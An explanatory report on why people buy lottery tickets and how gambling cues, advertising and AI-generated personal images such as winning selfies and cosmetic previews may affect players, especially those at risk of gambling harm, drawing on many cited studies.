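Useless information can also change how likely people think they are to win. Lotteries often publish how many prizes remain unclaimed in a scratch-card game, but players can't judge the odds from this figure unless they also know how many cards are left. In an experiment with 201 people, Walker, Stange and colleagues (2018), in *Unclaimed Prize Information Biases Perceptions of Winning in Scratch Card Gambling*, found that the figure still made participants feel more likely to win and more excited. A picture of the player on a beach is no more informative about the odds, so it might have the same effect.

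Some people get the odds wrong even when a researcher has just told them what the odds are. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, showed 3,064 Americans three boxes and told them that each was equally likely to hold a $1 bonus. About 22% still rated the boxes' chances as unequal.

Monson and colleagues found the same error rate whether or not people had chosen their box, and 17 earlier experiments by another team also did not find an effect of choice. The people who gave unequal odds tended to be more superstitious or to have more severe gambling problems. These results conflict with an older theory that choosing gives people an illusion of control. The psychologist Ellen Langer reached that conclusion after she sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers in 1975 and later asked what they would take for them. Those who had picked their own ticket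 wanted more than $8 on average, while those who had been handed one wanted about $2.

If this extends to lotteries, typing their own dream into an image app probably won't make players feel in control of the draw. A superstitious player might still see an image of themselves winning as a sign that they will win, though nobody has tested this.

### Why ticket holders refuse to swap

Some of the best evidence on imagined wins comes from people who already hold a ticket. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, gave each of 61 students in Haifa a lottery ticket for a book voucher worth about $17. They offered an expensive chocolate truffle to anyone willing to exchange their ticket for somebody else's. All the tickets had the same chance of winning, so a student who agreed would have the same gamble plus a truffle, but only 41% agreed.

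Misjudged odds explain little of this. In the same class, 80% said all the tickets were equally likely to win, and only 5 of the 36 students who refused thought their own ticket had a better chance.

Over seven experiments, Bar-Hillel and Neter ruled out several other explanations for students' reluctance to trade lottery tickets. Students were not simply suspicious of odd offers, because 91% of them exchanged a pen for an identical pen and one shekel. They were not attached to the piece of paper either, because 28 of 29 took the exchange and the shekel when they could copy their old number onto the new ticket. Only 17 of 32 did when the new ticket had a different number.

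Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that people expect to feel more regret if they lose with a new ticket than if they lose with the original. Some of their data did not fit this explanation well. Students who knew they would never find out whether their old ticket had won were no more willing to trade it, and the amount of regret students said they expected did not predict who would refuse. Bar-Hillel and Neter therefore proposed that the mere possibility of having given up a winner is enough to make people reluctant to trade.

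In 2007 the psychologists Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich suggested that how likely people think a ticket is to win does matter. *Lottery-ticket fate-tempting in Ithaca* (Martin G., 2010) reports that they ran four studies with 301 participants. People judged a ticket more likely to win after its owner had exchanged it, and even more likely if a win would be especially painful. According to the abstract, reprinted in Mind Hacks' *Why are people reluctant to exchange lottery tickets?*, people imagine the exchanged ticket winning, which makes a win seem more probable to them.

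This seems to contradict the Haifa students, who knew that the tickets were equal, but people's answers depend on how the researcher asks. Risen and Gilovich answered "Yes and no" to whether people really believe that exchanging a ticket makes the old one likelier to win. Hutson reports in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that 90% of people denied it when the pair asked for a rational answer, but 46% believed it when they asked for a gut answer. According to Futility Closet's *Imagining the Worst* (2021), people were also willing to put money on that feeling.

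This is more relevant to lottery pictures than the experiments on elections or diseases, because participants imagined a ticket winning and could work out that the odds were equal. It suggests that a picture could change a player's gut feeling without changing the odds they would quote. But these participants imagined a bad outcome, in which their old ticket won for somebody else. Risen and Gilovich think bad outcomes stir the imagination more than good ones, so a pleasant picture may have less effect. A generated image might make up some of the difference by supplying the scene.

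In *Magical thinking in predictions of negative events*, van Wolferen, Inbar and Zeelenberg (2013) twice repeated a related experiment by Risen and Gilovich on "tempting fate" and again found that people expect bad luck to follow a failure to take precautions.

Maimaran (2011), in *To trade or not to trade*, tested whether the vividness of a ticket matters. In the first of three studies, 76 students received a coloured ticket, either visible or in a sealed envelope. Those who could see the colour listed more thoughts about winning (3.1 against 2.4) and found it somewhat easier to imagine what they would do with the money. In the second, 133 students could exchange their ticket for a small payment, and 80% agreed when the ticket was hidden, compared with 63% when it was visible. In the third, 67 people online considered a hypothetical exchange, and those who knew their ticket's number expected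 more regret if they exchanged the ticket and it won.

Vividness may not have caused these differences. *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets* also reports that sealed envelopes made people more willing to exchange their tickets, but it treats the envelope as a way to prevent regret and does not mention vividness. Maimaran's participants also had good odds, a 50% chance in the first two studies, and they were deciding whether to keep a ticket, not whether to buy one.

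Fear of regret can also lead people to buy tickets. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven told Medical Xpress (2024) that people sometimes play because they worry about missing out, even though they realise it may not be a great idea. A player who has just seen an AI-generated image of themselves in Fiji might feel that skipping the draw means giving up the trip.

### How much a tiny chance weighs

People can also believe the published odds and still act as if they were better. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) describes lotto play as a standard example of this. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the decision weight $w$ that people give to a probability $p$ of a gain:

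$$w(p)=\frac{p^{g}}{\bigl(p^{g}+(1-p)^{g}\bigr)^{1/g}}, \qquad g=0.61.$$

If $g$ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With $g$ at 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, and a 50% chance as about 42%.

For the EuroMillions jackpot, $p$ is 1 in 139.8 million. The bottom of the fraction is then almost exactly 1, which leaves

$$w \approx \left(\frac{1}{139{,}838{,}160}\right)^{0.61} \approx \frac{1}{93{,}000}.$$

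The weight is some 1,500 times the probability.

That figure needs a strong warning, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to choices about probabilities between 1% and 99%, and the chance of this jackpot is 1.4 million times smaller than 1%. The figure also implies too high a value for the ticket. A weight of 1 in 93,000 on £107 million makes the ticket worth about £1,150. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated how the value of extra money falls as the sum grows. Allowing for that reduces the ticket's value to about £240, which is still far more than people pay for a EuroMillions ticket.

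Lockwood and colleagues used real ticket sales to estimate how much weight buyers give to the chance of winning. When nobody wins an American jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw, so jackpots rise and fall partly by luck. The researchers used these chance changes to measure how sales respond to the jackpot, and two price increases to measure how sales respond to the price. They estimated that a $1 increase in the jackpot's expected value raises sales more than three times as much as a $1 price cut. Someone who weighted prizes by their true odds would value the extra dollar of expected jackpot no more than the dollar off the price.

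Lockwood and colleagues calculated from these responses that players weight the jackpot at 221 times its probability. The estimate depends on their assumptions about how much a large fortune is worth to someone, but it is far below the multiple of roughly 2,000 that Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives for the same odds.

The formula also fails to predict how players respond to second prizes. In California these roll over too, and in 2014 one game's second prize ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million. This barely affected sales, although the standard formulas imply that players should respond even more to the second prize than to the jackpot, relative to expected value. A simpler rule fits better, in which players give the top prize a fixed extra weight if they have any chance of winning it. Under that rule, having a tiny chance rather than none matters a good deal to players, but doubling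 it makes little difference.

Advertising may be part of the reason. Lockwood and colleagues note that billboards and news reports publicise the jackpot, while Californians had to work out the next second prize for themselves. If publicity creates some of the extra weight, a picture of the player winning could add to it. The makers of "Picture a Win" wanted people to believe that winning was possible, and under the fixed-weight rule that belief leads people to buy tickets.

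### Prizes that stir emotion

A beach and a bank balance of £107 million can represent the same prize, but the beach may arouse more feeling. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued that people pay less attention to probability when a prize arouses strong emotion. In one study, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 70% took the money, but when they had a 1% chance of getting it, 65% preferred the kiss.

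If that is right, presenting the jackpot as a scene rather than a sum of money should make its poor odds count for less. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that feelings about a risk can differ from a person's calculation of it and then drive the decision. An image of winning looks much the same whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten million, so the excitement may hardly change with the odds.

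The kiss study had only 40 participants. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, ran the study again with thousands of people and did not reproduce the reversal. The project did not repeat Rottenstreich and Hsee's other studies, including one on electric shocks, so the general idea could still be right. But advertisers and regulators should not assume that an emotional picture makes people ignore the odds.

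### Paying for a daydream

If players are buying a daydream and we ignore the smaller prizes, the EuroMillions player paid £1.73 of the £2.50 ticket price for the pleasure of hoping. That is less than a cup of coffee costs, and the hope can last for days.

Survey answers support this explanation. Lockwood and colleagues asked people whether they enjoyed thinking about how life would be if they won, whether playing seemed fun and how willing they were to take risks. They also measured six possible sources of error, such as poor self-control and weak statistical reasoning. The errors alone accounted for 16% of the variation in spending, and adding the three measures of taste raised this to 36%. However, having a ticket may itself lead people to enjoy thinking about winning, so the survey cannot show which came first.

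Few players seem to feel cheated. In the survey, 71% said they played the right amount, and more people said "too little" than "too much". Lockwood told Knowledge at Wharton that he began the project sceptical of lotteries but became convinced that people get real enjoyment from them.

A generated picture could improve the daydream, but it could also replace the ticket. People usually need a ticket to daydream about a particular draw with any conviction, but a free lens shows them the holiday whether or not they buy one. Some may be satisfied with the picture, while others may find it hollow without a chance of coming true and buy a ticket for that chance.

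The pleasure explanation fits heavy players less well. One ticket is enough for a daydream, and a tenth ticket for the same draw adds little. Yet the top 10% of spenders in the survey accounted for 56% of all spending. Scratch cards may explain part of this, since each card has its own moment of suspense.

A picture of the player beaming on a beach might also exaggerate how much happier the prize would make them. Lockwood and colleagues cite a study of lottery winners in which an extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction by only 0.071 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the survey, however, people who expected money to bring more happiness did not spend reliably more on tickets after the researchers controlled for other differences.

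### Income and feeling poor

Poorer Americans spend somewhat more on lotteries than richer ones. In the survey, people with household incomes under $50,000 spent about $17 a month, and those with more than $100,000 spent about $13. The gap is modest in dollars but much larger as a share of income. Respondents also underreported their spending. Their answers imply national sales of $47 billion, but actual sales were $87 billion.

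*Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries*, by economists at Cornell University, used ten years of sales from 39 states to test whether poorer people buy lottery tickets simply as cheap entertainment. Lottery sales rose with poverty rates but cinema ticket sales did not, which is evidence against that explanation. The result is still consistent with people buying tickets to daydream about escaping poverty, because a film offers no chance of escape.

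Feeling poor, as well as being poor, may lead people to buy lottery tickets. In *Loving a bad bet*, Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein studied why people on low incomes buy tickets. In an experiment they published in 2008, they paid travellers at a Pittsburgh bus station to fill in a questionnaire, then offered to sell them scratch cards. On some forms the lowest income band was "less than $100,000", which put nearly everyone at the bottom of the scale, while on others the bands started much lower. The travellers made to feel poor bought about twice as many cards as the others.

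A picture of the player in a villa could have a similar effect by making their own home look shabby, although the experiment used an income scale and no images. Income itself seems to have less influence. When Lockwood and colleagues asked people how their lottery spending would change if their income doubled, they said it would fall by 1.4% on average.

### A cheap pleasure or a costly mistake

A charitable interpretation is that people knowingly pay a small sum for a few days of hope, and that a better picture makes the hope more enjoyable. A harsher one is that players make errors that cost them money, and those who can least afford it lose the most.

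There is good evidence that people buy lottery tickets partly because of biases. In a paper published in 2025, Lockwood and colleagues estimate that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries if they had full self-control, strong financial and statistical skills and correct beliefs about returns. The estimate relies on survey correlations, so it does not prove that these biases cause the spending. Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein argued that a single ticket can also seem worth its price to someone who never considers the total. Buying one EuroMillions ticket for each of the two weekly draws costs £260 a year. In *State Lotteries and Consumer Behavior*, the economist Melissa Kearney found that households paid for lottery tickets by cutting other spending, not other gambling, and that poorer households made larger cuts in proportion to their budgets.

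But error explains less than half of the spending (43%). Lockwood and colleagues attribute only about 30% of the extra weight that buyers give the jackpot to bias, and the rest to motives such as anticipatory pleasure. They calculate from those figures that the big American lotteries do more good than harm overall, counting the public revenue. The conclusion would reverse if bias were a little more than twice as large as they estimate.

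Their results also suggest that mistakes depend more on how much people play than on how much they earn. They attribute 46% of spending to error among people with incomes under $50,000 and 40% among those with more than $100,000, a fairly small difference. The gap between heavy and occasional players is larger. Bias accounts for 33% of the extra decision weight among high-income heavy spenders, and 17% among middle- and high-income people who buy only occasionally. A winning selfie could therefore be harmless fun for most people who see it, while the advertiser still makes much of its money from the minority who already spend too much.

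## How gambling images affect people at risk of harm

Someone who is trying to stop gambling may find it harder to forget a picture of themselves in Fiji than someone who plays the lottery once a month. Gambling disorder is the clinical diagnosis for persistent gambling that causes significant harm or distress. Surveys usually measure the looser category of problem gambling, often using the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Its nine questions cover topics such as guilt and borrowing money to gamble, and a score of 8 or more out of 27 indicates problem gambling. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* (Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues, 2022) puts problem gambling at 0.4–0.7% of adults in Australia and New Zealand, with a further 2–11% at moderate risk.

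Researchers have shown people with gambling disorder plenty of gambling pictures, and have measured what ordinary gambling advertisements do to betting.

### Pictures that set off craving

People with gambling disorder often show cue reactivity, which is craving or a bodily response triggered by sights and sounds linked to an addictive activity. The usual explanation is conditioning. A slot machine flashes and jingles when it pays out, and after enough wins the lights alone can make a person want to play.

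*Neural substrates of cue reactivity and craving in gambling disorder* (Limbrick-Oldfield, Mick and colleagues, 2017) compared 19 men in treatment at a London clinic with 19 men without gambling problems. Half the patients had gone a month or more without gambling. In a brain scanner, each patient saw photographs of betting shops and of the two kinds of gambling closest to his own habits, chosen from roulette machines, sports betting and slot machines. The other men saw similar sets. All the men had to imagine being in the place shown or using the object, and after every five pictures they rated the statement "I crave gambling right now" from 1 to 9.

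The patients reported more craving after gambling pictures than after neutral ones, but the controls did not. The patients' left insula and anterior cingulate cortex also responded more strongly than the controls' to gambling pictures, though not to pictures of sweet food. The longer patients had gone without gambling, the weaker their craving was (a correlation of −0.53). If this pattern holds generally, pictures seen in the first weeks after someone stops gambling would be the most dangerous.

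Material that is much less personal can also set off an urge to gamble. McTigue, Talk and colleagues (2024), in *Cue-Reactive Phenomenology Mediates the Relationship Between Positive Schizotypy and Cue-Reactive Urge*, recruited 70 people who regularly played poker machines, the Australian name for slot machines. All but two scored in the problem gambling range. Participants watched a three-minute video of two women making tea, then another of the same women playing poker machines. Their average urge to play was 3.0 out of 10 after the tea video and 7.2 after the poker machine video.

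The test statistic published with this result implies a sample far smaller than 70, so something in the analysis or its reporting is wrong. The rise itself looks secure. It averaged 4.19 points with a standard deviation of 3.08, which gives a standard error of

$$\frac{3.08}{\sqrt{70}} \approx 0.37,$$

and the rise is about 11 times that. A harder problem is that everyone saw the tea first. The researchers chose this order so that an urge from the gambling video could not carry over into the neutral one, but it means that some of the increase could come from time passing or from participants guessing the purpose.

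In *Using Virtual Reality in the Treatment of Gambling Disorder*, Bouchard, Robillard and colleagues (2017) asked 28 frequent and 36 occasional players of gambling machines to play four games for seven minutes each, in random order: Scrabble, a real gambling machine, a machine in a virtual bar, and a machine in a virtual casino. Participants completed a questionnaire after each game.

| Average score after playing | Scrabble | Real machine | Virtual bar | Virtual casino |
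|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent players: expecting gambling to be fun | 10.3 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| Occasional players: expecting gambling to be fun | 10.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Frequent players: desire to gamble | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Occasional players: desire to gamble | 5.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Virtual gambling affected the frequent players about as much as the real machine did. But their desire to gamble rose by less than a point in every case, and most of the gap between the groups came from the occasional players losing interest. For ethical reasons, the researchers also excluded people with the most severe problems, who might have reacted more.

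In a further trial by Bouchard and colleagues, with 25 people in residential treatment, virtual reality provoked urges to gamble no stronger than imagining gambling did. The sample was small, but the result suggests that heavy gamblers may need little visual prompting to feel an urge to gamble.

None of the three studies showed participants a generated picture of themselves winning. The brain-scanning study chose cues for each patient, but these were ready-made photographs of the patient's favourite games. The other two studies showed every participant the same material, a poker-machine video in one and virtual rooms in the other.

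The pictures also showed gambling, whereas a lottery selfie shows a beach. Few gamblers have learned to associate beaches with betting, so conditioning gives no obvious reason for a beach to provoke craving. The lottery's logo in the corner might be the stronger cue. Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues included betting-shop fronts for a similar reason, and they cite an experiment in which lottery cues produced only modest craving in regular horse-race bettors. A lottery picture may therefore provoke little craving in someone whose problem is roulette.

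There is some evidence that scenes of winning increase craving. *Assessing post-cue exposure craving and its association with amount wagered* (Ashrafioun, Kostek and Ziegelmeyer, 2013) cites a study in which people with gambling problems felt more craving after a video of someone winning money than after one of someone losing it. In the paper's own experiment, however, students who won most of their hands at computer blackjack reported no greater increase in craving than those who lost most.

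### From a passing thought to a craving

Conditioning explains why a cue brings gambling to mind, but most thoughts about gambling pass. In *Imaginary Relish and Exquisite Torture*, Kavanagh, Andrade and May (2005) proposed the elaborated intrusion theory of desire to explain why some grow into cravings.

According to the theory, a craving starts with an intrusive thought, which seems to come from nowhere but has a trigger, such as an advertisement or a bad mood. If the person associates the thought with pleasure or relief, they elaborate on it by recalling memories and building a mental picture of getting what they want. The picture is briefly enjoyable, but it also makes them more aware of what they lack, so they picture it again. This takes up working memory, which holds the small amount a person can think about at once, and leaves less room for other thoughts. The cycle ends when the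 person gets what they want or something else captures their attention.

A generated picture could trigger a thought about gambling and then supply a ready-made part of what the person goes on to imagine. The theory predicts stronger desire when an image is more vivid or more emotional, which suggests that a realistic picture of oneself would have a stronger effect than a vague daydream. A picture saved on a phone could also restart the process weeks later.

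Gabriele Oettingen's research suggests instead that pleasant fantasies relax people as though they had already succeeded. Kavanagh and colleagues agree that the fantasy is briefly pleasant but expect frustration to follow. Both could be right about different people. The fantasy may be enough for an occasional player but leave someone with gambling disorder, who can place a bet with a tap, wanting to gamble for real.

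What the picture shows also matters. *Interference-based methods to mitigate gambling craving* (Cornil, Rothen and colleagues, 2021) gives picturing oneself gambling and hearing the sounds of the game as examples of the mental images involved in craving. A picture of the player at a roulette table would fit that description better than one of the player in Fiji. But people who gamble to win back their losses may crave the jackpot itself.

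Cornil and colleagues tested the theory fairly directly in two experiments, each with 38 people who gambled at least monthly. Their most popular games were scratch cards and lotteries, so they are closer to the audience for a lottery selfie than the slot-machine players are. Participants listened to a guided gambling fantasy, then played a dice game rigged so that they won five scratch cards, which they were not yet allowed to scratch. Their craving became about 40% more intense, and the accompanying mental images grew stronger.

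The researchers then tried to break the cycle. If craving depends on visual images, a visual task should weaken it more than other tasks, because it uses the same mental resources. In one experiment, people pictured a bunch of keys in detail or popped bubble wrap to a beat. In the other, they played the video game Tetris or counted backwards in sevens. Craving fell after all four tasks, and the visual tasks did not reduce it detectably more than the others.

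This counts somewhat against the theory's emphasis on visual images, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 19 people. No group simply waited, so craving might have faded by itself. The first half of the experiments can't show that the fantasy raised craving, because everyone also won something. Clark, Rock and colleagues (2016), in *Cue-Reactive Rationality, Visual Imagery and Volitional Control Predict Cue-Reactive Urge to Gamble*, offer more support for the theory. Among 31 poker-machine players, changes in visual imagery and two other aspects of conscious experience helped to predict how much a gambling video increased the urge to play. This is a correlation, so a strong urge could just as well produce vivid images.

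Craving harms people mainly when they act on it. After the blackjack game, Ashrafioun and colleagues let their 79 students bet up to $5 of their pay, one dollar at a time, on drawing the only orange bead from a bag of 200. The prize was $50, so each dollar bet returned 25 cents on average. Students who reported more craving bet more, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they usually gambled. Most of the students were light gamblers. The experiment also did not manipulate craving separately, so a general taste for gambling might explain both the craving and the bets.

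### What advertising does to betting

Ratings of the urge to gamble do not measure how much money people lose. Studies of advertising measure betting more directly, but they cover ordinary advertisements rather than ones with AI-generated images of the viewer.

Reviews have linked gambling advertising to more gambling, particularly among vulnerable people. One of the latest is by McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2025), *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* Much of the research behind such reviews is observational, so the link could also arise because people who gamble a lot see more gambling advertisements and operators send them more offers. *The impact of gambling advertising on gambling severity* cites a study of 131 people with gambling disorder in which 46% said that advertisements had triggered them to gamble. Such self-reports may be unreliable,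 because people may not know what triggered them and can easily blame an advertisement.

The 2022 football World Cup provided a better test because two British channels, ITV and the BBC, shared the matches, and only ITV carried gambling advertisements. Viewers could not choose which channel showed a given match. In *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour* (2026), McGrane's team collected daily reports from 365 men in England who bet on football. The men placed 16% more bets in the hour around ITV matches than around BBC matches (confidence interval 7% to 25%), and 24% more in a ten-minute window (7% to 43%). The matches on the two channels were similar in length, audience and how evenly matched the teams were, so advertising is the most likely reason for the difference.

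The researchers excluded anyone with a history of gambling problems to avoid harming them, but 39 of the men still scored in the problem range. The main estimate is an average for the whole sample, so it does not show whether those 39 reacted more strongly than the others.

In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of emails, texts and app notifications, which are also the obvious way to send someone a personal picture. The participants were Australians who regularly bet on sports or racing, about half of them at moderate or higher risk of gambling harm. The researchers randomly assigned some to opt out of all direct marketing from their betting companies. Over two weeks, the 96 people who proved that they had opted out spent an average of $113 on bets, compared with $186 among the 131 who continued to receive messages. Those who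 opted out also reported 67% fewer harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

Those are large effects for a few unsubscribe buttons, and they are probably too large. The researchers dropped 151 people who had been told to opt out but sent no proof, while the comparison group had nothing to prove. People who finish a tedious task may well be better at controlling their betting. Suppose opting out had no effect at all. The missing 151 would then have had to spend enough to bring the whole opt-out group up to the comparison group's average:

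$$\frac{247 \times \$185.50 - 96 \times \$113.40}{151} \approx \$231.$$

That is 25% more than the comparison group spent, which is plausible for people who ignored the instructions. The experiment therefore can't settle the question alone. But in both this experiment and the World Cup study, people bet more in total when they were exposed to more advertising, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that advertising only moves customers between companies.

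Both studies concern sports and racing, where someone can act on an advertisement within minutes and then bet again. A twice-weekly draw offers fewer chances to lose control, so a EuroMillions picture is probably less dangerous than evidence from football or poker machines suggests. Scratch cards and online instant games are closer in speed to slot machines. The audiences also overlap, since 66% of the men in the World Cup study also played the National Lottery. A picture that is harmless as an advertisement for a draw could still bring someone back to an app that sells faster games.

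### Where the money comes from

A small group of customers supplies much of the money. Since the top 10% of lottery spenders in Lockwood and colleagues' American survey accounted for 56% of the total, the average person in that group spent

$$\frac{0.56/0.10}{0.44/0.90} \approx 11.5$$

times as much as the average person outside it. For the British gambling industry, a House of Lords committee concluded in *Gambling Harm – Time for Action* (2020) that 60% of profits came from the 5% of people who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one ranks people by spending and the other by risk. A rich person can spend heavily on tickets without coming to harm, and poorer players can get into trouble on much less.

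Harm is less concentrated among people with gambling disorder than these figures might suggest, because several times as many people are at moderate risk, though each of them suffers far less. The World Cup study cites the argument that, for this reason, most harm arises among low- and moderate-risk gamblers. Protecting only people with a diagnosis would leave much of the harm unaddressed.

### How targeting finds heavy players

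An online operator knows what each customer stakes, on which games and at what time of day. It can train a model on these records to predict who will respond to a message, send the message to those most likely to respond, and retrain the model on what they do next. With generated pictures, the operator could also use the model to choose the scene. If one customer bets more after seeing a villa and another after seeing a family reunion, the operator would show the first more villas and the second more family reunions.

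Such a system can target people at risk without anyone intending it. Suppose a picture raises every lottery player's spending by the same percentage. Based on the survey figures, sending it to a heavy player would bring in about 11.5 times as much as sending it to another player, so a model that maximises revenue would select heavy players first. If people with gambling disorder also react more strongly to gambling cues, the model would target them even more.

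At least one operator has used predictive software in a similar way. Satariano (2021) reported in the *New York Times* article *What a Gambling App Knows About You* that software used by the British company Sky Bet had marked a customer who had stopped gambling as someone to "win back" and estimated how much he would be worth if he returned. The case involved predictions and promotional emails but no generated images. Published accounts of the EuroMillions lens mention targeting by age but not by spending. Messages to existing account holders would be much better suited to singling out heavy players than a lens that every adult on Snapchat can open.

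### Using the same data to protect people

Operators reply that they can use the same records that identify valuable customers to spot those in trouble and step in. There is decent evidence that this can work. In *Reaching out to big losers*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, among the 0.5% of its customers who spent the most. Customers received a phone call about their spending, a letter, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (calculated from what people staked) fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% with no contact.

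A state-owned company may be more willing than a private one to give up revenue from the customers who spend the most. The trial also identified heavy spenders from simple spending totals, so it shows that contacting them helps, but not that AI is needed to find them.

With a more elaborate system, an operator could time gambling offers to moments of craving, using signals like those collected by an app that Dowling and colleagues designed for people who want to cut down. The app asks users about their cravings three times a day. When they seem vulnerable, it randomly decides whether to offer support, so the researchers can measure whether the support prevents the next bet. Their 2022 paper is a plan for the trial and has no results.

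Images might also help protect people from gambling harm. *An Imagery-Based Road Map to Tackle Maladaptive Motivation in Clinical Disorders* (May, Andrade and Kavanagh, 2015) describes a treatment in which people practise vividly imagining what they would gain by changing a habit, so that the new goal can compete with the craving. A generated picture of a player on a holiday paid for with money they had not gambled would be easy to make, but whether it would help or just remind them of gambling is untested.

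Any single operator also has an incomplete view of its customers' gambling. The men in the World Cup study held an average of six betting accounts each, and one held 49. A customer who stakes modest amounts with one company may have a serious problem across all his accounts, and that company's software would class him as safe to send a picture to.

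## Generated images in cosmetic, weight-loss and investment marketing

Cosmetic clinics can now buy software that shows people how their faces would look after treatment and estimates their income. Dental and weight-loss companies also use images of the viewer. Investment promoters rely heavily on pictures of wealth, but these still usually show the promoter rather than the viewer.

### Previews of the buyer's own face

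On 25 March 2026 RepeatMD, which sells software to clinics, announced a product called Ageless AI. According to RepeatMD's *Introducing Ageless AI* (2026), patients upload a selfie and see photorealistic previews of their face after fillers, laser treatment or hair restoration, or of their body after weight-loss drugs. They can also get a "beauty score" that ranks them within their age group, and see themselves 15 to 20 years older, with and without treatment. The software also rates how ready each patient seems to buy, from one to five stars. For about 70% of patients it adds an estimate of income and spending capacity, so that staff know whom to call first.

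RepeatMD tells clinics that before-and-after photos of strangers don't convince people, but that a picture of themselves stays with them. "The sale happens emotionally before they ever walk through your doors," the company wrote. It also says the pictures are clinically accurate and were reviewed by doctors, but the announcement doesn't compare any previews with real results.

Align Technology, which makes Invisalign dental aligners, has offered a simpler preview since March 2019. According to Dental Products Report's *Align Technology launches SmileView*, the SmileView tool turns a selfie into a picture of the user with straight teeth within 60 seconds. Invisalign explains in its small print that the software compares the selfie with a database of past patients' final outcomes, picks the closest "before" template and applies the matching "after" to the user's teeth. The phrase "final outcomes"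 suggests that the database leaves out people who gave up on treatment, in which case the preview is a forecast only for those who finish. Invisalign also offers dentists a lifelike video of a patient's possible future smile, which it calls a "dynamic conversion tool". In marketing, conversion means turning interest into a purchase.

The weight-loss company Noom has a feature called Future Me, which *Haut.AI and Noom Partner to Launch Future Me* (2025) announced that October. It shows users two versions of their own face up to 30 years older, one after healthy living and the other after a poor diet, too much sun and too little exercise. None of the lottery campaigns showed players what their life would look like if they did not buy a ticket. Noom also has a free web page, *See your future self*, which offers a 15-year version and then invites visitors to download the app for the 30-year one.

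Most of the AI pictures that have caused trouble in weight-loss advertising show invented people, not the viewer. Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, reported on TikTok advertisements for apps that track use of GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic. Dupré had earlier found, in *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked "Before-and-After" Photos*, that the online drug seller Medvi had altered photos of real people and presented them as its patients.

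### Wealth with somebody else's face

No public report seems to document a seller of trading, cryptocurrency or get-rich courses using the buyer's face. The technology is available. Product Hunt's *Bust Down AI* describes an app that puts the user on a private jet or in a mansion's driveway, wearing designer clothes. App A Day's *Future Self* sells generated pictures and videos of the user's hoped-for life, including "financial abundance", with the slogan "Stop trying to imagine your future. Watch it instead." Both apps charge for the images themselves, and neither uses them to sell an investment.

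Investment promoters have made large sums using images of other people's wealth. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Nevada's attorney general sued the company behind IM Mastery Academy, which sold trading lessons. They alleged that it lured young people with false or baseless earnings claims and with posts flaunting luxuries supposedly bought with trading profits. According to the FTC, the scheme had brought in more than $1.2 billion since 2018. By August 2026 the company had closed, and its leaders had to stop selling trading lessons and investment opportunities and give up assets worth over $90 million (FTC, 2026), roughly 7.5% of what the scheme had brought in.

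In February 2026, a British court sentenced seven influencers, some of them reality TV stars, for promoting an unauthorised currency-trading scheme to a combined 4.5 million Instagram followers. *TV stars and influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* (Jones, 2026) cites a figure from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that 80% of customers lose money on contracts for difference (CFDs), which are bets on price movements, often made with borrowed money. The FCA has written that illegal promoters use "the pretence of a lavish lifestyle, often falsely, to promote success".

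### What a seller promises with a picture

A surgeon who shows a patient a new nose is predicting what the product will do. The patient can later hold the picture up beside a mirror. A lottery shows a prize, and may show it quite accurately, but the purchase almost never leads there. If a million people each received a winning selfie and bought one EuroMillions ticket, the expected number of jackpots among them would be

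$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{139{,}838{,}160} \approx 0.007.$$

*Patient Perspective on Preoperative Simulation in Plastic Surgery* (El Sewify, Gorgy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies. Of 143 patients who had facial surgery after seeing a simulation, 106 (74%) said the result matched it.

A picture of a trader's yacht resembles advertising for both surgery and lotteries. The seller suggests that the product produces the outcome, through skill or good returns, as surgery advertising does, but most buyers will not get it, as with a lottery. The seller also claims that this person bought this yacht by trading, when the money may have come from selling lessons or the yacht may be rented.

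Showing the buyer instead would remove that last claim, because buyers would know that a generated picture of themselves on a yacht is not a record of earnings. A trading advertisement that depicts the viewer might therefore contain fewer claims that a regulator could prove false than current advertisements do, even if it were just as persuasive.

### What previews do to patients

The best experiment on this comes from cancer surgery. Godden, Micha and colleagues randomly assigned 117 women to three groups before an operation to remove a breast tumour (*Three-dimensional simulation of aesthetic outcome from breast-conserving surgery compared with viewing photographs*, 2021). All the women heard a description of how their breasts were likely to change. One group heard only that, the second also saw photographs of similar patients, and the third also saw a simulation on a 3D image of their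 own body. The women then marked on a 10-point line how confident they were that they knew how they would look after surgery.

| Preparation | Median confidence | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.2 | 2.6–7.8 |
| Photographs of other women | 8.0 | 5.7–8.7 |
| Simulation on own body | 8.9 | 8.2–9.5 |

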